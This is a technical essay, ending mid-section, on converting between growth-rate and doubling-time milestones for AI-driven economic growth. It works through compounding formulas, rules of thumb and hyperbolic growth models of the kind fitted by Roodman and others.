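# Converting between growth-rate and doubling-time thresholds when economic growth is accelerating

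## Growth rates, doubling times and the milestones defined by them

Gross world product (GWP) is the total output of the world economy in a year, corrected for inflation. People who forecast the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often use it to define milestones. International bodies publish GWP statistics, so two people who disagree about what counts as intelligence can still agree on whether world output grew by 30% in a year. Some forecasters choose a growth rate, such as 10%, 20% or 30% a year, while others choose a doubling of world output over four years or one year.

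When an economy grows at a steady rate, one line of arithmetic converts a growth-rate threshold into a doubling-time threshold or the reverse. But most of these forecasts concern an economy whose growth is accelerating, and the same arithmetic can then misdate a milestone by years.

### Output, growth rates and doubling times

The annual growth rate, r, is the percentage by which output rises over a year. An economy that produces 100 units in one year and 103 in the next has r = 3%. The continuous growth rate, g, is the growth rate at a single instant, expressed per year. If a bank adds interest continuously at 26.2% a year, an account ends the year 30% larger because the interest itself earns interest. Steady growth with g = 26.2% therefore has r = 30%. In general, g = ln(1 + r) when growth is steady, where ln is the natural logarithm. The two rates hardly differ at today's pace (r = 3.1%,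 g = 3.05%), but they differ by several percentage points at the speeds in AI forecasts, so a threshold of "30% growth" is slightly ambiguous unless the author specifies which rate is meant.

"Doubling time" has two meanings, which agree only when growth is steady. The constant-rate doubling time is how long output would take to double if today's growth rate, g, never changed. It equals ln 2 / g, or about 0.693 / g. A completed n-year doubling occurs when output is first twice what it was n years earlier. An economy whose growth has just jumped can have a constant-rate doubling time of four years without having doubled its output in the last four years, or even in the last twenty.

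The standard source for current world growth is the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), a survey published every spring and fall. The October edition forecasts world growth of 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Output doubles in 22.7 years at 3.1% annual growth and in 20.1 years at 3.5%.

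The figure also depends on how countries are weighted. The IMF's headline number weights them by purchasing power, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries and so gives more weight to fast growers such as India. World growth appears slower at market exchange rates. The IMF's April forecast for 2026, as reported by the brokerage JM Financial Services, is 3.1% on the headline measure and 2.6% at market rates. The lower figure implies a doubling time of 27 years. The present rate can't be stated more precisely than about 3% a year, or a doubling in about a quarter of a century, but that is precise enough here because the milestones are several times higher.

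### Exponential and super-exponential growth

Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays the same, so every doubling takes as long as the last. In everyday speech the word often means "faster and faster", which is true of the absolute increases, since 3% of a large economy is more than 3% of a small one, but not of the percentage rate. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, exponential growth is a straight line and super-exponential growth curves upward.

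The table compares one economy of each sort. Both start at 100 and grow by 3% in the first year. The numbers are hypothetical, and the second economy's growth rate rises by about half every year, which is a far faster acceleration than any on record.

| Year | Output at a steady 3% | Accelerating economy: growth over the year (r) | Accelerating economy: output | Accelerating economy: constant-rate doubling time at that r |
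|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 103 | 3% | 103 | 23.4 years |
| 2 | 106 | 5% | 108 | 14.2 years |
| 3 | 109 | 8% | 117 | 9.0 years |
| 4 | 113 | 12% | 131 | 6.1 years |
| 5 | 116 | 18% | 154 | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 119 | 27% | 196 | 2.9 years |
| 7 | 123 | 40% | 274 | 2.1 years |
| 8 | 127 | 60% | 439 | 1.5 years |
| 9 | 130 | 90% | 834 | 1.1 years |
| 10 | 134 | 135% | 1,961 | 0.8 years |

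After three years the two economies are still close, at 109 and 117. After ten, the steady one has grown by a third and the accelerating one almost twentyfold.

Output per person in the most technologically advanced countries has grown roughly exponentially, at about 2% a year, for some 150 years. Over the last 10,000 years, though, GWP has grown super-exponentially, as Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. In the data he uses, world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. If those rates stayed constant, GWP would double in roughly 2,300, 230 and 23 years respectively. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. A naive extrapolation puts the next one, to 30%, within a few decades. Davidson is cautious about this extrapolation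 because the early figures are uncertain and the recent, better data show no acceleration. He concludes that growth above 30% by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

The usual explanation for accelerating growth is a feedback loop. In the account Davidson favours, more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop stopped in the late nineteenth century, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI systems that could do people's work, including research, might restart it, because output can be spent on more AI systems.

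William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) models a different loop, in which computers and software substitute for labour and help to produce more computers and software. His illustrative simulation holds the number of workers constant, has technology make capital 10% more effective each year, and assumes that capital can replace labour fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, where anything above 1 is enough for growth to take off). Growth then rises slowly for decades and goes off the top of his chart after about 70 years. Four of his six tests for such a process in American data were negative or ambiguous, and the other two put the takeoff a century or more away.

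Models of accelerating growth differ in how the growth rate rises. On a hyperbolic path, it rises so steeply that the formula gives infinite output at a finite date. In other models, the growth rate rises for a while and then levels off at a ceiling.

### The milestones in use

Five wordings account for most of the discussion:

- Nordhaus defines an economic "Singularity" as the time when the economic growth rate crosses 20% a year.
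- Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a widely used forecast while at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, calls AI "transformative" if it makes the world economy grow about ten times faster than now, or roughly 20–30% a year.
- Davidson, her colleague there, uses "explosive growth" for GWP growth of more than 30% a year.
- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a "slow takeoff" is one in which the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval.
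- Other forecasters wait for the first year in which world output doubles, which means r = 100%.

One-line definitions of these milestones omit details that can affect when a milestone is reached. Nordhaus writes of "the economic growth rate" without saying whether he means the world's, and he tests American data. If growth accelerated in one country first, that country's growth rate could pass 20% while GWP growth was still well below it.

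In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra worded her milestone differently, describing a world economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. That is growth of 32% a year, just above the 20–30% range. The mismatch arises because "ten times faster" can be read in two ways. A 25-year doubling time corresponds to annual growth of r = 2.8%. Multiplying r by ten gives 28%, but dividing the doubling time by ten gives 32%, because this multiplies the continuous rate g by ten and the growth then compounds within each year.

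Cotra forecasts the year in which someone could afford to train a model that *would* transform the economy if many copies of it were at work everywhere. The growth would show up in the statistics only later, once people had put the copies to work. A forecast of transformative AI by 2050 is therefore a different claim from a forecast of 30% growth by 2050, even if both use 30% growth as the threshold.

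*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for and against such growth, uses a stricter version of the 30% threshold. Its opening pages define explosive growth as annual GWP exceeding 130% of its maximum over all previous years. This prevents a partial recovery from a fall in output from counting. If a catastrophe cut world output from 100 to 70 and output recovered to 95 the next year, it would have grown by 36%, which meets the "more than 30% growth" threshold even though the world is poorer than before the catastrophe. Under the stricter version, output would have to exceed 130. If output never falls, both thresholds are first met in the same year.

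Both are used on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts. One question, *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), is whether world GDP will grow by at least 30% in any of the fifteen years after such a system appears. Another is in which year output will first exceed 130% of its previous peak.

Christiano's wording differs more fundamentally from the other four because it specifies the order of two events but no date or speed at which anything must happen. A slow takeoff in his sense could therefore begin in 2030 or in 2130. The fuller version quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) requires a *complete* four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling, and likewise an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Forecasters also use the four-year doubling alone as a milestone,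 as in WilliamKiely's Metaculus question *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020), which is about whether one will occur before 2050.

### Where the wordings come apart

When growth is constant, each growth rate corresponds to exactly one doubling time, so a forecaster can state any of these thresholds either way. Output that doubles every four years grows by 18.9% a year, and output that grows by 30% a year doubles every 2.6 years.

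This link does not hold for the accelerating economy in the table. In year 6 the economy grows by 27%, far above the 18.9% that gives a four-year doubling at constant growth, and its constant-rate doubling time is down to 2.9 years. Yet output that year is only 1.8 times its year 2 level, because growth was slower in the three preceding years. The first four-year doubling is completed in year 7, which is also the first year in which annual growth exceeds 30%. The four-year doubling therefore coincides with 30% growth, rather than with the 18.9% growth that is equivalent to it at a constant rate. The first one-year doubling follows in year 10.

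The gaps depend on how quickly the growth rate rises. If it doubles every two years, growth takes about fourteen months to rise from Nordhaus's 20% threshold to Davidson's 30%, and a forecaster can treat the two as nearly the same event. If it doubles every twenty years, the same rise takes almost twelve years.

Growth can also jump and then stop rising. Suppose an economy goes from 3% to 20% growth in a single step and stays there. It reaches the 20% threshold in its first year at the new rate but completes a four-year doubling only in the fourth year, even though 20% is slightly higher than the constant rate that corresponds to a four-year doubling. It never reaches 30% growth or a one-year doubling.

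These gaps affect how to read existing forecasts. On one Metaculus question, the median forecast for the first year with output above 130% of its previous peak was January 2055. On another, a partly different group of forecasters gave a 43% chance to a four-year doubling before 2050. These answers are consistent if the forecasters have in mind an economy that accelerates as sharply as the one in the table, because the two milestones then arrive almost together. They are hard to reconcile if one converts at constant growth, because the four-year doubling then looks like a much lower threshold that should be reached well before the other.

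## Converting between a constant growth rate and a doubling time

People often make small errors when converting thresholds, even when growth is constant. The exact formula needs a calculator, so most of them use a mental shortcut such as dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate. This works well for ordinary economic growth of 2% or 3%, but at 30% growth it gives a doubling time that is almost four months, or 12%, too short.

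### The exact formulas

Suppose output grows by r every year. After one year it is (1 + r) times its starting level, after two years (1 + r)² times, and after n years (1 + r)ⁿ times. Output has doubled when (1 + r)ⁿ = 2. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides turns the power into a multiplication, n × ln(1 + r) = ln 2, and so

n = ln 2 / ln(1 + r).

At 30% growth, ln 1.3 is 0.262, so the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.262 = 2.64 years. This matches a year-by-year count, in which output goes from 100 to 130, 169 and then 220, passing 200 during the third year. Replacing ln 2 with ln 10 in the formula gives the time to a tenfold increase, which is 8.8 years at 30% growth.

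To go from a doubling time to a growth rate, take the nth root of both sides instead:

r = 2^(1/n) − 1.

The fourth root of 2 is 1.189, so output that doubles in four years grows by 18.9% a year.

Both formulas assume that growth compounds smoothly within each year. Smith (2000), in *The 72 Rule and Other Approximate Rules of Compound Interest*, notes that a bank would usually pay simple interest for a final partial year. At 30% annual growth, the doubling would then come eleven days earlier, but no economic forecast is precise enough for that difference to matter.

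### Where the rules of 70, 72 and 69.3 come from

For growth rates up to 100%, the logarithm in the formula equals an endless sum:

ln(1 + r) = r − r²/2 + r³/3 − …

When r is small, the first term nearly equals the whole sum. At 3% growth, r is 0.03 and r²/2 is 0.00045. Dropping the later terms gives the rule of 69.3, which is n ≈ 0.693 / r, or 69.3 divided by the growth rate in percent.

The dropped terms make ln(1 + r) a little smaller than r, so doubling always takes a little longer than the rule of 69.3 implies. A larger numerator corrects for this. The right numerator for any growth rate is that rate, in percent, multiplied by the exact doubling time. It is 70 at about 2% growth (the rule of 70), 72 at about 7.8% (the rule of 72), 76.0 at 20%, 79.3 at 30%, and 100 at 100%, where doubling takes one year. The rule of 69.3 is exact for any continuous growth rate, but for annually compounded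 rates it is exact only in the limit as growth approaches zero.

People still use the rule of 72 partly because 72 is easy to divide. It is divisible by 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 12, as UC Riverside's lecture notes on compound interest point out. The Italian mathematician Luca Pacioli described the rule in 1494 but gave no derivation, according to Chance's *How the Rule of 72 Can Provide Guidance to Advance Your Wealth*. Australian investors often credit it to the adviser Henri Aram, who told Smith he had learned it from an elderly American on an ocean cruise.

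### From growth rates to doubling times

The table sets the exact doubling times, in years, beside the rules of thumb. The last column is a better shortcut, explained below.

| Annual growth rate (r) | Exact doubling time | Rule of 70 | Error of the rule of 70 | Rule of 72 | 69.3 / percentage + 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.45 | 23.33 | −0.5% | 24.00 | 23.45 |
| 10% | 7.27 | 7.00 | −4% | 7.20 | 7.28 |
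| 20% | 3.80 | 3.50 | −8% | 3.60 | 3.82 |
| 30% | 2.64 | 2.33 | −12% | 2.40 | 2.66 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 | −30% | 0.72 | 1.04 |

At annual growth rates of 10% or more, the rule of 70 underestimates the doubling time by roughly 0.3 years. This error hardly matters when output takes seven years to double, but it is nearly a third of a one-year doubling time.

Small errors in a doubling time also compound over long periods. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, rounds 7% growth to one doubling a decade and concludes that people who have children at 30 could expect those children to become eight times richer than they are. The exact multiple after 30 years is 7.6, so the rounding makes little difference. Rounding 20% growth to three doublings a decade would cause a larger error, because three doublings a decade requires 23.1% growth. It would imply that output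 rises 512-fold in 30 years, when the true figure is 237-fold.

The better shortcut comes from keeping one more term of the sum. If ln(1 + r) is about r − r²/2, which is r × (1 − r/2), then dividing by it is nearly the same as dividing by r and multiplying by (1 + r/2). The doubling time becomes

n ≈ (ln 2 / r) × (1 + r/2) = ln 2 / r + (ln 2) / 2.

The growth rate cancels out of the second part, which is always 0.3466 years. The doubling time in years is therefore approximately 69.3 divided by the percentage growth rate, plus 0.35 (about four months). For 30% growth this gives 2.31 + 0.35 = 2.66 years, which is a week too long. For 100% growth it gives 1.04 years, which is 16 days too long. To estimate the growth rate from the doubling time, one subtracts 0.35 from the doubling time and divides 69.3 by the result. A four-year doubling time gives 19.0% growth, very close to the true 18.9%,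 but a one-year doubling time gives 107% instead of 100%.

Smith, who derives this formula, doubts that anyone would use it, since the exact one is hardly more trouble. That is fair for anyone with a calculator, but the formula's constant four-month term also explains why the older rules fail at high growth rates. The rule of 69.3 omits this term, and the rules of 70 and 72 compensate for it only near the growth rates at which they are exact.

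### From doubling times to growth rates

| Doubling time | Exact annual growth rate (r) | Continuous growth rate (g) | Growth rate by the rule of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 9.1% | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| 4 years | 18.9% | 17.3% | 17.5% |
| 3 years | 26.0% | 23.1% | 23.3% |
| 2 years | 41.4% | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| 1 year | 100% | 69.3% | 70.0% |

Halving the doubling time exactly doubles the continuous rate but more than doubles the annual rate, because growth compounds more within the year. The thresholds are therefore further apart as annual growth rates than they appear as doubling times. For example, doubling in three years requires 26% annual growth, while doubling in two years requires 41%.

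A forecast of doublings can be converted to a growth rate only if it says how long each doubling takes. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Imas discuss a tweet by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas equate this with growth of 100% a year, which is correct if each doubling takes a year, but the words they quote don't specify an interval. Two doublings spread over the decade would need growth of only 14.9% a year. That is within the 10–15% range that they attribute to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and list as a separate and much milder prediction.

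Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the AI essay *Situational Awareness*, gives an even wider range. He expects growth rates of 30% a year and beyond, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". Two doublings in a year multiply output by four, which is growth of 300%, though the rule of 70 would give 140%. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes him as the basis for one of its growth scenarios and uses the 30% figure. At that rate output doubles every 2.64 years, compared with every six months at two doublings a year.

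### Annual and continuous compounding

A continuous rate of 30% produces more growth over a year than an annual rate of 30%, because the growth compounds within the year. Growth of 15% in each half-year compounds to 32.3% over the year, since the second 15% applies to a larger economy. Four quarters at 7.5% give 33.5%, and twelve months at 2.5% give 34.5%. As the steps get shorter, the total approaches 35.0%, which is e^0.3 − 1, where e is about 2.718. An economy with a continuous rate of 30% therefore grows by 35.0% a year and doubles in 0.693 / 0.3 = 2.31 years, compared with 2.64 years at an annual rate of 30%. After ten years it is 20 times its original size, compared with 14 times at the annual rate.

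Economists can usually ignore the distinction. Econbrowser's *Use of logarithms in economics*, a post by the economist James Hamilton, gives the example of a 4% return, which continuous compounding raises to 4.08%. But the gap grows roughly with the square of the rate. It is less than a tenth of a percentage point at 4%, five points at 30%, and 72 points at 100%.

One of Hamilton's readers describes a spreadsheet mistake in which people measure growth as the change in the logarithm of output, which gives a continuous rate, and later rebuild the level of output as if that rate were an ordinary percentage. At 3–5% growth, the error is easy to miss. At 30% growth, the logarithm rises by 0.262 a year, and rebuilding the series at 26.2% a year shows output rising tenfold over a decade, when it actually rose almost fourteenfold.

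Whether a growth figure is an annually compounded rate or the continuous rate g depends mostly on its source. Official statistics on economic growth normally use annual compounding. The St. Louis Fed's *Data Units in FRED®* (2021), a guide to the bank's public economic database, shows that the headline growth rate of US output is a compounded annual rate, although users can display a series with continuous compounding instead. Theoretical models of growth mostly treat time as continuous, so a rate taken directly from their equations is usually g. If a forecaster runs such a model until g reaches 0.30 and reports that date as the arrival of 30% growth, the reported date is too late, because a g of 0.30 is equivalent to about 35% growth with annual compounding.

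### Converting there and back

Dividing 69.3 by an annual growth rate treats that rate as continuous, and the rule of 70 does almost the same, so the last two columns of the table of growth rates are very close. A threshold can also change when different people convert it using different methods.

Suppose a forecaster sets a milestone at 30% annual growth. A second person converts this to a doubling time with the rule of 70 and gets 2.33 years. A third converts that doubling time back with the exact formula and gets 34.6%. If the third person had also used the rule of 70, they would have gotten 30% again, and nobody would have noticed that the doubling time was wrong.

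Using the rule of 70 to convert a doubling time to a growth rate makes the threshold easier to reach, not harder. The rule converts a four-year doubling time to 17.5% annual growth, but output growing at that rate takes 4.3 years to double. It converts a one-year doubling time to 70% annual growth, at which output takes almost 16 months to double.

The effect of this on a forecast date depends on how fast growth is accelerating. If the annual growth rate doubles every two years, it rises from 30% to 34.6% in five months and from 70% to 100% in about a year. If it doubles every twenty years, the first increase takes four years and the second takes ten. In the slower case, someone who uses the rule of 70 to forecast when the constant-rate doubling time will fall to one year will pick a date a decade too early.

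### "Every 2–3 years" and "ten times faster"

In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson summarises his longer study for general readers. He describes growth of 30% a year as the economy doubling every 2–3 years and growing ten times faster than it does today.

The first description is accurate, since an economy growing at 30% a year doubles every 2.64 years. But it can't replace the 30% threshold, because doubling times of two to three years cover annual growth rates from 26% to 41%. An economy growing steadily at 27% doubles every 2.9 years, which fits the description but falls short of explosive growth. If the growth rate doubles every twenty years, it takes more than thirteen years to rise from 26% to 41%.

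"Ten times faster" is less exact, for the same reason as in Cotra's milestone. Starting from 3%, ten times the annual rate is 30%, while ten times the continuous rate, or a tenth of the doubling time, comes to 34.4% a year. (Anyone who takes the 3% itself for a continuous rate arrives at 35.0%.)

Davidson illustrates the idea by compressing ten years of economic growth into one. Ten years of 3% growth raise output by 34.4%, so the illustration corresponds to annual growth of 34.4% rather than 30%. At 30%, one year contains 8.9 years of today's growth. He also estimates that the electrification of Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. At 30% growth, the same calculation gives just under eight years. That is close enough for an illustration, but the gap between 30% and 34.4% is as large as the error introduced by the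 rule of 70.

In the longer study, Davidson uses "roughly ten times faster" even more loosely, applying it to Cotra's threshold of 20–30% a year. Measured by doubling time, 20% growth is 6.2 times faster than 3% growth and 30% growth is 8.9 times faster, so no part of the range reaches ten.

A threshold of "ten times faster than now" also depends on the figure used for current world growth, which varies with the year and how countries are weighted: 2.6%, 3.1% or 3.5%. Ten times those annual rates is 26%, 31% and 35%. Cutting the corresponding doubling times to a tenth would require growth of 29%, 36% and 41%. The threshold can therefore be anywhere from 26% to 41% a year, or a doubling every two to three years.

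The two measures differ more at larger multiples. If output doubles every year, it is growing 33 times faster than today as measured by the annual growth rate, but only 23 times faster as measured by the doubling time.

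## Time between growth thresholds on a hyperbolic path

How long growth takes to rise from 10% to 30% a year depends on how quickly it accelerates. A forecaster can assume a speed, such as a growth rate that doubles every two years, or derive one from a model of why growth accelerates. Hyperbolic growth is the simplest model of this kind, and it roughly fits estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years. On a hyperbolic path, a single number determines the time between any two thresholds.

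### The equation and the gap formula

Output y grows hyperbolically when

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B), with B greater than zero.

The left side is the speed at which output rises, in units of output per year. The feedback exponent, B, measures how much faster a larger economy grows, and s sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by y gives the continuous growth rate:

g = s · y^B.

If B were zero, the growth rate would always equal s and growth would be exponential. If B were 1, the growth rate would double whenever output doubled. With B = 0.55, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

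Because g is proportional to output to the power B, it rises in percentage terms B times as fast as output does. With B = 0.55 and a continuous growth rate of 10%, the growth rate is itself rising by 5.5% a year. At 30% it is rising by 16.5% a year. In symbols, dg/dt = B · g². The reciprocal of the growth rate behaves more simply, since

d(1/g)/dt = −(dg/dt) / g² = −B.

So 1/g falls by the same amount, B, every year. It reaches zero at the asymptote date, when the formula gives infinite growth. Counting back from that date,

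g = 1 / (B × years left to the asymptote).

A path therefore has growth rate g1 when it is 1/(B · g1) years from the asymptote and g2 when it is 1/(B · g2) years from it. The threshold gap is the difference:

gap = (1/B) × (1/g1 − 1/g2).

Neither s nor the size of the economy appears in this formula. Both affect when growth reaches 10%, but from then on, how fast it climbs depends only on B and the growth rate itself. An economy that reaches 10% growth in 1950 and one that reaches it in 2150 take equally long to get to 30% if they have the same B.

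The constant-rate doubling time, ln 2 / g, also falls linearly. With B = 0.55, it is always 38% of the time left to the asymptote, so it shrinks by about four and a half months every year. Falling from four years to one takes 7.9 years.

The economy's next doubling takes less time than its current growth rate implies, because growth speeds up during the doubling. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference by applying the same equation to AI software that improves itself, with an illustrative exponent of 0.39. If the software's constant-rate doubling time is 4.5 months, its next doubling takes 3.9 months and the asymptote is 16.7 months away. If the next doubling itself takes 4.5 months, the asymptote is 19 months away.

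### Roodman's estimate of B

The value B = 0.55 comes from David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Roodman, then a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, assembled estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In 1990 prices, the series starts at $1.6 billion (4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year) and ends at $73.6 trillion. The early figures are very rough, and he gives the oldest about a third as much weight as the newest.

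To estimate B, Roodman adds two terms to the hyperbolic equation: a constant rate of appreciation or depreciation, and random shocks that permanently alter what follows. If a plague delays an invention by a century, everything that depends on the invention comes later too. Drawing the best-fitting curve through these points would instead treat every war or plague as a temporary departure from a fixed path. For each data point, Roodman's model gives a probability distribution for the next one, whether that is ten years later or five thousand. He chooses the parameters that make the actual sequence most likely.

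Roodman's preferred fit gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the median asymptote year is 2047. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a version for general readers, gives a 95% range of 16 years either side of that date. Statistical tests firmly reject exponential growth.

That range covers only the error in estimating the median. It excludes the spread of dates that random shocks would produce around the median, and it assumes that the model is right. Roodman also fits the model to three other selections of the data, which include estimates back to 1 million BCE, annual figures after 1950, or both. Across all four fits, B runs from 0.43 to 0.63 and the median asymptote year from 2073 to 2041. He also compares his data with an alternative series for early output by the economist Brad De Long, ending both in 2000. The median asymptote year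 is 2031 with his own data and 2022 with De Long's.

The model also underpredicts growth during the Industrial Revolution and overpredicts recent growth. When Roodman fits it only to the data before each point, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 is above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been low relative to its predictions.

### The gaps between 10%, 20%, 30% and 100%

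The thresholds are annual rates, so we first convert them to continuous rates. Annual growth of 10%, 20% and 30% corresponds to g = 9.5%, 18.2% and 26.2%, and the reciprocals are 10.49, 5.48 and 3.81 years. With B = 0.55, the gap between 10% and 20% is (10.49 − 5.48) / 0.55 = 9.1 years. The table gives the other gaps, in years, for several values of B.

| B | 10% to 20% | 20% to 30% | 10% to 30% | 30% to 100% |
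|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 13.4 | 4.7 |
| 0.55 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 12.1 | 4.3 |
| 0.6 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 2.4 |

Growth takes three times as long to rise from 10% to 20% as from 20% to 30%, whatever the value of B. Lowering a milestone from 30% to 20% brings its forecast date forward by about three years, and lowering it further to 10% brings the date forward by another nine.

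The statistical uncertainty in B has a modest effect. Values within two standard errors of Roodman's estimate, from 0.45 to 0.65, give a gap of 10 to 15 years between 10% and 30% growth. The choice of method could matter more. The economist Michael Kremer estimated a B of about 1 from population data in 1993, which would halve every gap, while Roodman gets 0.56 for population with his own method.

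Converting annual growth rates to continuous ones hardly changes the gaps between thresholds. Putting 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 straight into the formula still gives 9.1, 3.0 and 12.1 years, with errors of less than two weeks. This is because 1/ln(1 + r) is close to 1/r + 1/2, and the 1/2 cancels when one reciprocal is subtracted from the other. It doesn't cancel if someone uses an unconverted rate to measure the time from a threshold to the asymptote, or converts only one of two thresholds. Either mistake shifts the answer by ten or eleven months.

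These figures date each threshold to when the instantaneous growth rate reaches it. Growth measured over the preceding year reaches each threshold about half a year later, so the gaps between thresholds are almost unchanged.

Many economists distrust any formula that reaches infinity at a finite date. Robert Solow, whose growth model is standard in textbooks, joked about the difference between a quantity exceeding any bound eventually and doing so "before Christmas". Roodman agrees that output can't become infinite. New technology takes time to spread, and economic activity draws on limited flows of energy and natural resources. When he adds depletable resources to a more detailed simulation, output explodes and then collapses.

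The infinity matters less for the thresholds because growth crosses them while the formula still describes a finite economy. With B = 0.55, growth passes 10% nineteen years before the asymptote and 30% seven years before it. But the delays that would prevent an infinity could also lengthen the gaps between thresholds. Li and colleagues show that even a short fixed delay between an improvement in AI software and its use in research removes the infinity. Growth still accelerates, but more slowly than the hyperbolic formula implies.

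### Why the starting point matters more

Roodman's data end in 2019, 28 years before an asymptote in 2047. With B = 0.55, the growth rate in 2019 on a hyperbolic curve with that asymptote is 1 / (0.55 × 28), or 6.5%. World output actually grew by 2.9% that year, a rate the curve had passed in 1983.

Actual growth also slowed, whereas growth on the hyperbolic path rises over time. In the series Roodman uses, world output grew by an average of 5.0% a year in the 1960s and 3.6% a year between 2010 and 2019.

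A forecaster can instead start a new curve from today's actual growth. At 3% a year, g is 2.96% and the asymptote is 1 / (0.55 × 0.0296) = 61.5 years away. The table compares the two curves, which have the same B.

| Annual growth rate | Years before the asymptote | Date on the curve with an asymptote in 2047 | Date on a curve starting at 3% growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.1 | 2028 | 2068 |
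| 20% | 10.0 | 2037 | 2078 |
| 30% | 6.9 | 2040 | 2081 |
| 100% | 2.6 | 2044 | 2085 |
| Asymptote | 0 | 2047 | 2088 |

Changing the starting point moves every date by about 40 years, over three times the gap between 10% and 30%. (The dates in the third column come from a smooth curve. With random shocks included, the median for the first year of 30% growth is 2043, according to Davidson.)

Much smaller changes in the starting rate also matter. The IMF's headline growth figure for 2026 is 3.1%, but its figure at market exchange rates is 2.6%. Starting from the lower figure delays every threshold by 11 years, so the choice of how to weight countries moves the forecast almost as much as the choice between a 10% and a 30% threshold. The formula is this sensitive because growth is low for most of the path. Of the 61.5 years between 3% growth and the asymptote, 42 pass before growth reaches 10%.

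On a hyperbolic path with B = 0.55, output must also increase 53-fold for growth to rise from 3% to 30%. Anyone who expects 30% growth while the world economy is still near its present size is implicitly assuming a different path.

### How growth left the curve

Starting the curve at 3% growth today also means assuming that the feedback still operates, but Davidson dates its end to around 1880, at least in the richest countries.

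He argues that if the world doubles its workers and machines while technology stays the same, output doubles, because people could build a copy of every factory. If technology also doubles, output quadruples, because any number of factories can use the same idea at once. In Roodman's example, people reinvest the extra output in workers, skills, machines and research, and output rises from 1 to 4 in one generation and from 4 to 36 in the next.

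This acceleration depends on higher output leading to more people as well as more machines and ideas. The link from output to population broke during the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families. World births per woman fell from 5.0 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s, according to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites. Higher output still led to more machines and better technology, but Davidson thinks this feedback alone was too weak to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Growth in the leading economies therefore settled at a roughly constant rate.

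The timing of the model's errors supports this account. Davidson notes that hyperbolic models predict too much growth in output per person in the leading economies after 1900 and in world output after 1960.

A well-known forecast of world population went wrong for the same reason. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 population estimates covering two thousand years. Their B was close to 1, and they put the asymptote at Friday, 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

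When B is 1, each doubling takes half the time left to the asymptote. Starting from 3 billion people in 1960, the curve reaches 6 billion in 1993 and 12 billion in 2010. By the end of 2025, population on the curve is doubling every six months, according to Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026). The real population reached 6 billion in 1999. It was about 8.3 billion in October 2026, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The asymptote date, November 13, 2026, passed uneventfully.

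The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, said the curve stayed fairly accurate for about three decades after publication, until around 1993. But population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then begun to slow. A forecaster who checked only the number of people would have missed this change for 25 years, but could have seen it much sooner by checking the growth rate. The same check on Roodman's curve for output shows growth of 6.5%, against an actual 2.9%, which is a strong reason not to take the curve's dates literally.

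A single hyperbolic curve may also be the wrong description. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refits population data up to 2023 and finds that growth was roughly exponential at first and became hyperbolic only around 1700. Extrapolating the hyperbolic phase gives an asymptote in 2030. As Davidson acknowledges, most research on very long-run growth also describes a structural change around the Industrial Revolution instead of one smooth acceleration.

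Davidson still thinks the feedback was important. He cites Kremer's comparison of five regions long isolated from one another, in which their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. But five regions is a small sample, and Eurasia may have led partly because it had better plants and animals to domesticate. If growth mostly rose in steps, Roodman's B is an average across those steps and is little help in estimating how quickly growth would rise from 10% to 30% in the next one.

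### Switching to a faster curve

If AI restored the missing feedback, the new growth path might differ from the old one. Raising and training a person takes about twenty years, while a company can run more copies of an AI system as soon as it has the chips.

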